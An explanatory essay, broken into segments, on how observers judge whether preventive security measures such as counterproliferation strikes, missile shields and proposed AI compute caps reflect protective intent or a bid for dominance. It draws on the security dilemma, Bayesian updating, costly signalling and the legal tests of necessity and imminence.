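# How protective intent is judged when one actor takes preventive safety measures

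## Preventive action and the question of motive

Preventive action means acting against a danger expected later rather than an imminent one. States have taken it against rivals whose growing strength they feared, and governments and companies now propose it against the risks of advanced AI. An actor that removes a danger to everyone often ends up stronger, so onlookers can see the same act as protection or as a grab for power. Political scientists, lawyers and moral philosophers have tried to explain how to tell the two apart.

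Suppose only one state in a region has nuclear weapons, and a neighboring rival is building a reactor that could produce material for a bomb. The nuclear state destroys the reactor in an air strike. Its government says it has saved the region from a bomb, but the strike also leaves that state as the region's only nuclear power. Specialists call this a counterproliferation strike, meaning an attack intended to stop another state from acquiring nuclear or similar weapons. The best-known real case is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

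Suppose a state with the only nuclear weapons in its region strikes a rival's reactor. The facts of the strike may not settle whether the state wanted to protect people or keep its monopoly. It might strike before the reactor is fueled to spare the people downwind, or because the job is easiest then. It might hit nothing else out of restraint, or because nothing else threatens its monopoly. It might keep its own weapons to deter the next danger, or because it likes having them. Even if inspectors later find papers proving that the rival wanted a bomb, the motive remains unclear, since that bomb would have both endangered the region and ended the monopoly.

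After the raid, the government made a protective claim, which is an actor's statement that it means its measure to reduce a danger rather than to gain power. Others may suspect that the raid was a bid for dominance, a measure by which an actor intends to gain lasting power over others. The audience for the claim is everyone whose judgement of the measure matters. It may include the target, third states, courts, rivals and the public, and they may disagree with one another. A state that wanted only safety but became dominant has not made a bid for dominance, because a bid requires that intention, but its neighbours must live with the same imbalance. A government's motives can also be mixed. One minister may vote for the raid because he fears the bomb, and another because he enjoys the monopoly.

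Pre-emptive action, unlike preventive action, is taken against an attack that the actor believes is about to happen, as when a state fires first because its rival's missiles stand ready on their launchers. The political scientist Jack Levy separates pre-emption from preventive war, which he treats as one of many strategies that rest on a better-now-than-later logic. Politicians blur the terms, as the Bush administration did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq when it spoke of pre-emption while describing a threat that was still developing. The difference bears on motive because a state that pre-empts can often point to something others can check, such as troops massing at a border, while a state that acts preventively has only a forecast. If the preventive measure works, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

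### The security dilemma

Doubts about motive would arise even among states that all wanted peace, because of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make others less safe. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced this dilemma to groups living side by side with no authority over them. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them.

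The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time by thinking about how wars look afterwards. In a lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) said that people in the midst of battle see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that their predicament set them at cross-purposes. The following year he attributed the trouble to leaders' inability to enter into the fear that others have of them. A government knows that it means no harm and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, adopt his name for this problem, the "irreducible dilemma".

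Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this kind of suspicion, whereas Herz thought that rivals could come to see each other's fear. *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, brings out this disagreement. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), an essay on the site QOSHE, contrasts Butterfield with the realist Hans Morgenthau, who held that people tend to follow their interests and emotions even when their knowledge supports a different course. Morgenthau's view is harsher than either of the others. If he is right, a state that proved its good motives beyond doubt might still meet resistance from neighbours who dislike being weaker.

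Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a person can put bars on the windows or avoid dark streets without alarming anyone except criminals, but states have few ways to protect themselves that don't threaten others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough to do so could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary argued that no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin, while a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest. He was right about the danger from a German fleet, but the Germans knew that Britain could take their colonies and trade in any quarrel, whether or not it had built its ships for that purpose.

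Jervis analyses such situations with two games, which can be read as illustrating the two motives. In the Stag Hunt, each player most prefers mutual restraint and arms only out of fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player most prefers to arm while the other holds back. The numbers rank the outcomes for one state, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome | State that wants safety (Stag Hunt) | State that wants advantage (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
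|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It arms, the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the other arms | 1 | 1 |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ranks are scores and p is the chance that the other side holds back. The state that wants safety expects 4p + (1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so it arms whenever p is below one half. The state that wants advantage expects 3p + (1 − p) from holding back and 4p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so in a single round it arms whatever p is. In a tense region, where every government puts p below one half, both kinds of state arm, so an onlooker can't tell from the arming which kind a state is.

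A state's motive can be hard to judge even when its weapons look defensive. George W. Bush's government presented its missile defences as a shield against limited attacks from states such as Iran and North Korea. Booth and Wheeler recount the critics' reply that a shield can also help a state that disarms its enemy by striking first with its own missiles. They divide the problem for other states into a dilemma of interpretation (what is the shield for?) and a dilemma of response (should one deter its owner or reassure it?), and a wrong answer is harmful either way.

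According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. A preventive strike is hard to tell apart from an offensive act, since it uses offensive weapons for a purpose that the state calls defensive. Unlike shipbuilding, it also harms its target deliberately, so misunderstanding isn't needed to explain the target's alarm. The dilemma applies instead to the neighbours, who lost nothing in the raid but now wonder whether their own reactors might be next.

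Real fear can also accompany domination. Metternich, who directed Austria's foreign policy after the Napoleonic Wars, claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states. According to a summary of his reasoning quoted by Jervis, every state is sovereign at home and must not interfere in the affairs of others, but a false step at home may disturb a neighbour's repose, which is itself interference. Great powers therefore have a duty to supervise small states, in the name of everyone's independence. Austria had reason to be afraid, because it had strong powers on every side and revolutions abroad could spread to its own lands. Britain, safe on its island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, and British leaders rejected the doctrine. Even if Austria's fear was sincere, the Italian states had not chosen it as their supervisor.

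### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether people accepted the striking state's account is a separate question from whether they were right to accept it. Perceived legitimacy is an audience's belief that the actor had the right to do what it did. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, uses "legitimacy" in roughly this way, to mean an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. He adds that this belief does not determine whether an outsider would consider the rule or institution just.

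An action is legitimate in the normative sense if the actor in fact had the right to take it, whatever audiences believe. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish this sense from legitimacy in the eyes of audiences. They observe that people who disagree about the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are typically arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people think it does. Their subject is a standing right to make rules, while for a single raid the narrower question is whether the actor had the right to carry it out. Their point that legitimacy requires less than full justice still applies, so a measure could be legitimate even if it distributed its burdens unfairly.

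Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval of the conduct as right, and cognitive legitimacy on an arrangement being comprehensible or taken for granted. A neighbour within range of the rival's future missiles may welcome the raid out of self-interest. A distant government may approve because it thinks the spread of nuclear weapons is wrong, and another may hardly react because it has long assumed that this state polices its region. Hurd would not count the neighbour's relief as a belief in legitimacy, because he treats self-interest as a separate reason for going along with something. His stricter usage seems better for judging protective claims, because approval based on self-interest lasts only as long as the interest does. The neighbour may change its mind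 about the raid when it starts a reactor of its own.

The same raid can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Suppose an agent inside the rival's government proved to the striking state that the rival would use its first bomb as soon as it had one, and that only force would stop it. The state cannot publish the proof without getting the agent killed. On any view that permits preventive force at all, the state had the right to strike, but hardly anyone believes that it did. Now suppose the aircraft, target and announcement were the same, but there was no agent and no such plan, and the state convinced everybody with forged documents. The raid then has full perceived legitimacy, although the state had no right to strike.

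### Why good motives are not enough

Even when a government is sure of its own motives, how others see them matters, because its target will act on what it believes. Citing research on complex organisations, Hurd notes that coercion tends to cause resentment and resistance even while it produces compliance, and that each use makes willing compliance less likely the next time. A state that believes its reactor was destroyed in a bid for dominance has good reason to retaliate, or to build the next reactor where aircraft cannot reach it.

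Rivals who were not the target may arm in response. Booth and Wheeler use the term "security paradox" for cases where states that seek only their own security provoke one another and all end up less secure. A protector who sets one off has helped to produce the kind of danger it meant to remove. Third parties may also withhold their help. Jervis reports that when Bismarck wanted other powers to help him preserve the status quo after 1871, mistrust left over from his earlier aggressions made this harder. A state that wants to stop bomb programmes permanently will need its neighbours' intelligence, their export controls and perhaps their airspace, and they can refuse all of these without using force.

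Well-meaning actors can also make the mistake of treating every objection to their measures as an admission of hostile intent. At Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. As Jervis explains, a state reasons this way when it assumes, usually wrongly, that the other side already knows the state's arms are for protection.

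Audiences can also be too trusting. British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War began. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for dealing with a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe. Audiences therefore have some reason to discount protective claims, and an honest protector has to expect them to do so.

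### Why AI developers face the same doubt

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Some people fear that one company or state could use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let the holder impose its will on all others and keep doing so.

An AI developer can end up in much the same position as the nuclear state. The leading company might warn that frontier models are becoming dangerous and ask governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train one. The cap would protect everybody if the danger is real, but it may also keep the company's competitors behind it. Or the company might say it must build the most powerful system first because others would be careless with it. A sincere protector and a company bent on dominance would then do the same work, for some years at least. The September 2026 call to slow AI raises this question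 of motive in a real case.

Two of the difficulties Jervis describes among states apply almost unchanged to companies. The first is that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a board can replace a chief executive faster than most countries change their government. The second is that a state which makes itself safe by becoming more powerful than most others gives them little assurance that it will behave well, because it would lose little if cooperation broke down. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage would be the extreme case. Its motives might be excellent when it took the lead, but nobody else could hold it to them afterwards.

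## How observers infer motive from an act

An onlooker who cannot know a government's motive can still ask how likely a protective actor was to do what the government did, and how likely a dominating one was. The further apart these chances are, the more the onlooker learns from the act. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

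posterior odds = prior odds × (chance a protective actor does this ÷ chance a dominating actor does this)

The odds compare the probability that the actor wants to protect with the probability that the actor wants to dominate. Prior odds express what the onlooker believed before the act, and posterior odds express what the onlooker should believe after it. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A 50% belief that the actor is protective means odds of 1 to 1, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

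The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to the nuclear state that bombs its rival's reactor. In illustration A, the onlooker sees only the raid. In B and C, the state later opens its own nuclear plants to international inspectors, and the onlooker takes that into account too.

| Illustration | Chance if protective | Chance if dominating | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
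|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Raid, undecided onlooker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| B. Inspections, undecided onlooker | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| C. Inspections, distrustful onlooker | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 10% | 31% |

The onlooker in A learns nothing about motive from the raid, however dramatic it was, because either kind of state would probably have carried it out. In B, odds of 1 to 1 that the motive is protective become 4 to 1, or 80%. In C, odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or about 31%, so the distrustful onlooker still thinks domination is the more likely motive. The gap between the onlookers in B and C has grown from 40 percentage points to 49, though neither has made a mistake, so disagreement after a sincere gesture doesn't prove that anyone is biased.

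A second gesture of the same strength would raise the distrustful onlooker's confidence to 64%, and a third to 88%, if each were independent evidence. That assumption is doubtful, because a government that has faked one gesture will probably fake the next.

Refusing to admit inspectors also lowers trust. With the same numbers, a protective state refuses with a probability of 0.4 and a dominating state with a probability of 0.85, so a refusal lowers an undecided onlooker's estimate that the state is protective from 50% to 32%. The state loses trust even if it has a good reason to refuse, such as hiding weak points from saboteurs.

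### When a signal separates the two motives

Nobody can directly observe how likely each kind of actor is to send a signal, so theorists of costly signals try to work out these chances from what each kind stands to gain. A signal separates the two kinds completely if it costs more than a dominating actor gains from others' trust, but no more than a protective actor gains from it. If it costs too little, dominating actors will send it too, and if it costs too much, even protective actors won't. Between these limits, the chance that a dominating actor sends the signal is zero, so an onlooker who sees it should become certain that the actor is protective, even if they began by thinking this only 10% likely.

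A gesture shows a protective motive only if a dominating actor would be unwilling to make it. This condition is hard to meet because a dominating actor may gain more from being trusted. If its neighbours relax, a protective state can spend less on defence, but a dominating state can take what it wants. Suppose trust is worth 6 to the protective state and 10 to the dominating one. Burning money can't prove a protective motive, because any sum large enough to deter the dominating state would be more than trust is worth to the protective one. But by opening its plants to inspectors, the protective state might lose only 3, from reduced secrecy, while the dominating state would lose 12, from giving up a weapons programme. Only the protective state would then gain overall from allowing inspections. A state that wants to show a protective motive should therefore look for things to give up that it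 can do without but a dominating state would need.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by bearing them in advance, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually through punishment by voters at home. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American threats to fight for distant interests believable.

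That history matters because a state can prove it is willing to fight without revealing why. If the nuclear state spends a fortune on tanker aircraft for its raid, the expense shows that it badly wants the reactor gone, which is true whether it fears only the bomb or plans more raids. Scrapping its long-range bombers afterwards would be better evidence of its motive, although that is also a sunk cost. Its leader could instead tie the state's hands by promising voters and allies never to attack a plant that inspectors have cleared. A leader planning more raids expects to be punished for breaking this promise, while one who feared only the bomb expects to keep it. Such promises may fail once an actor expects a decisive strategic advantage, because they work only if someone can punish the leader for breaking them.

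### Telling defence from offence

Jervis combines his two questions, whether defence has the advantage and whether it looks different from attack, into four possible worlds. The most dangerous is one where attack has the advantage and defensive and offensive measures look alike. A frightened state then does best to arm for attack, and its neighbours can't distinguish it from an aggressor. The safest is one where defence has the advantage and the measures look different. A state that wants only safety can then buy forces that nobody fears, and a state that buys offensive forces gives its neighbours a warning.

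If offensive and defensive measures look alike but defence has the advantage, states may misread one another, but they can wait and see without much risk. If the measures look different but attack has the advantage, states can identify an aggressor by what it buys. Even then, a peaceful state may find purely defensive forces too expensive and buy offensive ones, which makes it look like an aggressor.

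In Bayesian terms, Jervis is asking whether the likelihood ratio differs from 1. A weapon's design is only part of the answer. Fortifications cannot be used to invade, but those Germany built on its western border in the 1930s helped it hold off France while it attacked Poland. In 1973, Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles protected the army it sent across the Suez Canal. An observer therefore has to ask what else the protection would allow its owner to do.

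Scholars disagree about how often observers can judge motives correctly. Defensive realists think that states mostly seek security and can sometimes show it through the forces they choose. Offensive realists think that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so each does best to gather power. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, explains that offensive realists see no hope in such signals, because aggressors have reasons to hide their intentions and could easily send the same ones. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state that seeks only security often has to make itself more vulnerable to attack to show its motives.

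### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into a shield against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He admitted in the speech that people could see defensive systems as part of an aggressive policy if a country paired them with offensive ones. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, described the shield that way in *Pravda*. He said the United States was still improving its offensive missiles and wanted to be able to strike first.

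An example with invented figures shows why an American missile shield worried the Soviet Union. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the shield stops 80% of those fired. If the Soviet Union fires them all, 200 get through and the United States is in ruins. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 950 warheads on the ground, the Soviet Union can fire only 50 in return, and 10 get through. A leaky shield that is of little use against a full attack can therefore greatly help a country that attacks first. Each superpower relied on being able to retaliate for its safety, so protecting American cities could make Soviet cities less safe.

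Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) treats the arms competition of the Reagan years as a case of the security dilemma. A missile shield would have appealed both to a president who wanted to protect Americans and to one who wanted to attack the Soviet Union and survive. Seeking a shield was about equally likely under either motive, so it left Soviet leaders as distrustful as before.

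Reagan tried to show that his planned missile shield was meant for protection by promising to share the technology. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Any president, whatever his motive, could have made the promise and broken it once the shield was ready, so Gorbachev had little reason to revise his view. He instead asked Reagan to keep the research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. A president who wanted to strike first would have had reason to refuse, but so would one who sincerely wanted protection, because the restriction would have delayed the shield.

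Reagan's own offer to scrap all ballistic missiles within ten years was closer to a signal that could distinguish between the motives, because those missiles were the weapons best suited to a surprise attack. But it would have let the Americans keep their strength in bombers and cruise missiles, and Gorbachev wanted every strategic weapon included. A suspicious observer could read even this offer as a bid for advantage.

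### Building trust in small steps

Andrew Kydd, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argues that states which want only security can always reassure each other, and that they should start with something less important. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes his model and tests it on people. Two players play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each whether to cooperate or defect. Benign players have the preferences of Jervis's Stag Hunt, and hostile players have those of his Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player knows their own type but only the probability of the other's being benign or hostile. Both see the other's first choice before making their second.

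The payoffs allow a direct check of the separating condition. In units of a third of a dollar, a benign player in the final round earns 3 if both players cooperate, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A hostile player earns 2 if both cooperate and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, with the other payoffs unchanged. The opening round has the same payoffs multiplied by its stakes, s.

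Suppose the other player has a one in three chance of being benign, and that in the opening round benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect. A hostile player expects 5s/3 in that round from defecting and 2s/3 from cooperating, so it gives up s by pretending to be benign. A benign player expects 4s/3 from defecting and s from cooperating, so it gives up only s/3 by cooperating. For both types, trust raises the final payoff from 1 to 3 if the partner is benign, an expected gain of 2/3. Hostile players therefore have no reason to pretend if s is more than 2/3, and benign players will cooperate as long as s is no more than 2. When s is between those limits, cooperation proves that a player is benign.

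Kydd is right that some suitable range exists however low trust falls, but the range can become tiny. If the chance that the other player is benign is one in ten, the same calculation puts s between 0.20 and 0.25. A state would have to choose an issue a fifth to a quarter as important as the one it really cared about, and its rival would have to measure the importance in the same way. I doubt that diplomats can aim so precisely. <!-- -->

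Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates at Purdue University, in 18 sessions that produced 8,046 observations. They varied the opening stakes from one fifth of the final stakes to twice the final stakes, and the chance that a player was benign from one third to two thirds. After the opening round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

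As Kydd expected, cooperative signals were stronger evidence of benign motives when the stakes were higher. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Since about half the players were benign overall, a benign player was roughly 1.5 times as likely as any other player to send a cooperative signal at the lowest stakes, and 5.5 times as likely at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at middling stakes, as the model predicts.

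Benign pairs cooperated much less often than they should have. Across all levels of trust, they cooperated in the final round just over 40% of the time at the best stakes. The highest rate in any condition was 54%, when players had a two-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner. When that chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes, although the model predicts that all of them should cooperate at some of those stakes.

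Part of the failure came from unjustified pessimism. Players defected in the opening round 43.4% of the time in conditions where a rational benign player would have cooperated. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in that round had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Those who defected when they should have cooperated also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 among those who cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave.

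### Why the same signal divides its audience

Unlike participants in the laboratory, who all knew the payoffs, people outside it have to judge for themselves how likely a hostile state would be to make a given concession, and they may judge in a way that suits what they already believe. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to revise their view of Iran were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals increased disagreement among Americans.

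Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's beliefs and dismissing evidence that doesn't. But Bayes' rule alone could produce some of the same pattern. With a likelihood ratio of 4, someone who starts at 50% moves up by 30 points, while someone who starts at 1% moves up by only 3, so firm distrust is hard to shift even in someone who weighs the evidence fairly. The larger departure from this simple model comes when people also disagree about the ratio. A hawk who thinks a deceitful Iran would have signed just as readily as a sincere one takes the ratio to be 1 and shouldn't move at all. That view may be prejudice or a reasonable theory of how deceitful governments behave, and a survey answer alone may not show which.

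A natural remedy is to ask people to imagine the other side's point of view. Herz had hoped that rivals could learn to do this, and Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, note that the idea has shaped the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations in the United States. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested it with matching survey experiments in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries showed the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma, and Chinese respondents showed more of it. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. Abbe (2026), reviewing research on culture and cognitive bias for American policymakers, also warns that the exercise can worsen conflict between the two countries.

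This result has two possible explanations. People who imagine themselves in Beijing's or Washington's position may realise that the other side is afraid and conclude that it is about to arm. They may also imagine the other side with the motives they already attributed to it. Butterfield thought leaders could not enter into a rival's fear, but even a leader who did might still decide to arm first.

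A state trying to reassure another country may face several audiences there. For *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed American foreign policy experts and the public, asking in part which Chinese signals might make them feel less threatened. They argue that Americans disagree about competition with China more than the usual talk of a consensus suggests. A Chinese government trying to appear less threatening would therefore have to decide which Americans it most needed to convince.

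### What leaders pay attention to

Governments rarely leave such judgements to one person. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment in which people assessed an adversary's resolve alone or in small groups. Groups initially judged the adversary more resolved than individuals did, and they revised their views less when they received new information. The experiment concerned willingness to fight rather than motive, but if groups judge motive in the same way, a cabinet that starts out suspicious will be harder to reassure than its members would be individually.

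For her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archival records to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders paid less attention to the adversary's costly actions than theories of international relations imply they should, and relied more on their existing beliefs and personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain, for instance, came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that Hitler would keep his word. Intelligence services put more weight on changes in the adversary's military strength, so a leader and his analysts could reach different conclusions about the same country.

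The end of the Cold War shows how hard it is to separate these influences. Kydd treats it as a success for costly signals, and Gorbachev certainly sent some. He signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops. But by May 1988 Reagan was saying that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. The troop cut cannot have changed his mind, because it came later. The missile treaty might have, but so might his meetings with Gorbachev, to which Yarhi-Milo gives a large role. Personal impressions have some value as evidence, since a leader may give something away in conversation, but a dominating leader can easily be charming, as Chamberlain found.

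### What surveys can show about leaders

Most experiments on these questions use students or members of the public, who have never had to decide whether to trust a nuclear rival. The usual objection is that leaders think differently. Kertzer tested this objection in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) by comparing 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary citizens. He found that political scientists exaggerate the differences, and that many of the gaps in attitudes come from the basic make-up of elites as a group rather than from their expertise.

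In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how the politicians judged resolve, as they did among the public. But the politicians, like the Americans judging Iran, interpreted the signals partly through their existing views. How much they believed the signals varied a good deal with their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

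These studies give some reason to treat ordinary respondents as stand-ins for leaders, but less reason to think that a signal matters as much in a real crisis as it does in a questionnaire. Researchers measuring the effect of a signal, or of something like United Nations approval, describe it clearly and make sure that people notice it. A leader may hear of it in the same week as a border incident, a hostile speech and a doubtful intelligence report. Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found that treatment effects shrink when researchers add context to their scenarios, which suggests that short scenarios overstate a signal's effect.

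Archives show which evidence leaders discussed, but not how they would have reacted to a different signal in 1938. Yarhi-Milo's cases are also few, and all of them concern great powers that had long been rivals. Surveys, however, are direct evidence of how the public reacts. That reaction matters because a leader who binds himself with a public promise depends on voters to notice when he breaks it.

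## Necessity and imminence as tests of preventive war

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows why a declining state may start a preventive war even when both sides agree about who would win and know exactly what the other wants. War destroys things both sides want, so there is nearly always some division of the disputed goods that both prefer to fighting. But the rising state cannot commit to respecting that division once it has grown stronger.

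Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on. The winner takes the whole territory, and the fighting permanently destroys a fifth of its yield. A war now is worth 56 a year to the declining state (70% of 80) and 24 to the rising one, so both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35. But next year the rising state could expect 56 from a war, so it will no longer settle for 35, and the declining state can keep at most 44. Even if the rising state gives up all 100 this year to avoid war, the declining state will have received 276 after five years, compared with 280 from attacking at once. After that, it falls behind by another 12 every year.

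*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition. Let Δ be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d the share of the value that war destroys. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it attacks whenever Δ(1 − d) > d. The condition holds in the example because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, the left side would be 0.08, and the state would prefer peace with 68 a year. Large, rapid shifts of power are dangerous because the rising state cannot credibly offer enough to make up for them.

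Fearon uses Germany in 1914 to illustrate the problem. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what it would allow Russia to do in the Balkans, even if Russia never attacked them. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Their fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war. Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

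In this account, the declining state fears having to accept unfavorable peace terms later, rather than being attacked. Fearon makes the same point about the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to demand concessions. A government that fights to prevent this can truthfully say that it faced a danger, though its rival would also be right to say that the war preserved a balance of power that suited the attacker.

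A rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving up part of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. An attacker that refused such an offer would find it hard to claim it had no choice.

### The *Caroline* and the Charter

Lawyers have mostly asked whether the attacker had a choice, which is easier to judge than why it attacked. If an enemy is about to invade, a state may strike first even if it also welcomes the chance to weaken a rival. The best-known version of this test comes from the 1837 raid on the *Caroline*, an American steamer that Canadian rebels had leased. Canadian militiamen under a Royal Navy commander crossed into the United States, seized the ship, and set it on fire above Niagara Falls.

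In the correspondence that followed, Secretary of State Daniel Webster told the British that they had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to stay within the limits of that necessity. According to Lawfare, the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted Webster's standard. The two governments never agreed on whether the raid had met it.

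The political scientist Michael Doyle thought that the British raid on the *Caroline* in 1837 did not meet Daniel Webster's rules of necessity and imminence, and that Webster drew them up to assert American sovereignty, as quoted in Christopher Preble's review of Doyle's 2008 book *Striking First*. In a discussion with Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, published by the Carnegie Council as *Striking First* (2008), Doyle said he could find only one case that came close to meeting the rules. On 8 December 1941 the Netherlands acted against Japan ahead of a likely Japanese attack, though he thought even those facts were a little problematic.

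The United Nations Charter of 1945 made the general rule stricter. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. The Security Council may authorise force against a threat to the peace. Without its authorisation, a state may fight only in self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers still dispute whether those five words abolished the right to strike first. On the strict reading, a state must wait until the attack begins. Others stress that the same article calls the right "inherent", and conclude that the Charter left Webster's narrow exception in place. A third group would widen the exception. Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that imminence is only one part of necessity. A state may strike,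 on his account, if three things are true:

- its adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack, or measures tantamount to one;
- alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable;
- competent intelligence indicates that force is needed now.

The last condition can hold long before any attack, if the adversary will soon be too strong for anyone to stop.

Fearon's declining state always faces a closing window of this kind, because it must act now or lose the chance, even though nobody plans to attack it. Oakley's test therefore relies on its first condition to exclude wars over bargaining power. But he thinks that a state which builds a devastating arsenal, and has the intent and ability to use it, already begins to meet that condition. The judgement then depends on the adversary's intent, which outsiders are least able to check.

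Few governments have endorsed the wider view. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) counts four that have and some 190 that have not yet done so, and argues that customary law cannot form this way. After the 2026 strikes on Iran, Just Security described a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that the operation went beyond what Article 51 permits.

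### The case for acting before a threat is fully formed

The most influential argument for a wider right came from George W. Bush's government. At West Point in June 2002, Bush said that a country that waits for threats to materialise fully will have waited too long. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* notes that earlier presidents had claimed a right to pre-empt urgent threats, while Bush claimed a right to disarm an enemy who might become dangerous later.

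George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 includes a chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*. The chapter accepts that lawyers had often made pre-emption depend on an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. It argues that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such warning, because they could conceal their weapons and deliver them covertly. It also argues that deterrence, which had worked against a cautious Soviet Union, was less likely to work against leaders willing to gamble with their people's lives and would not work against terrorists who sought death. It concludes that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

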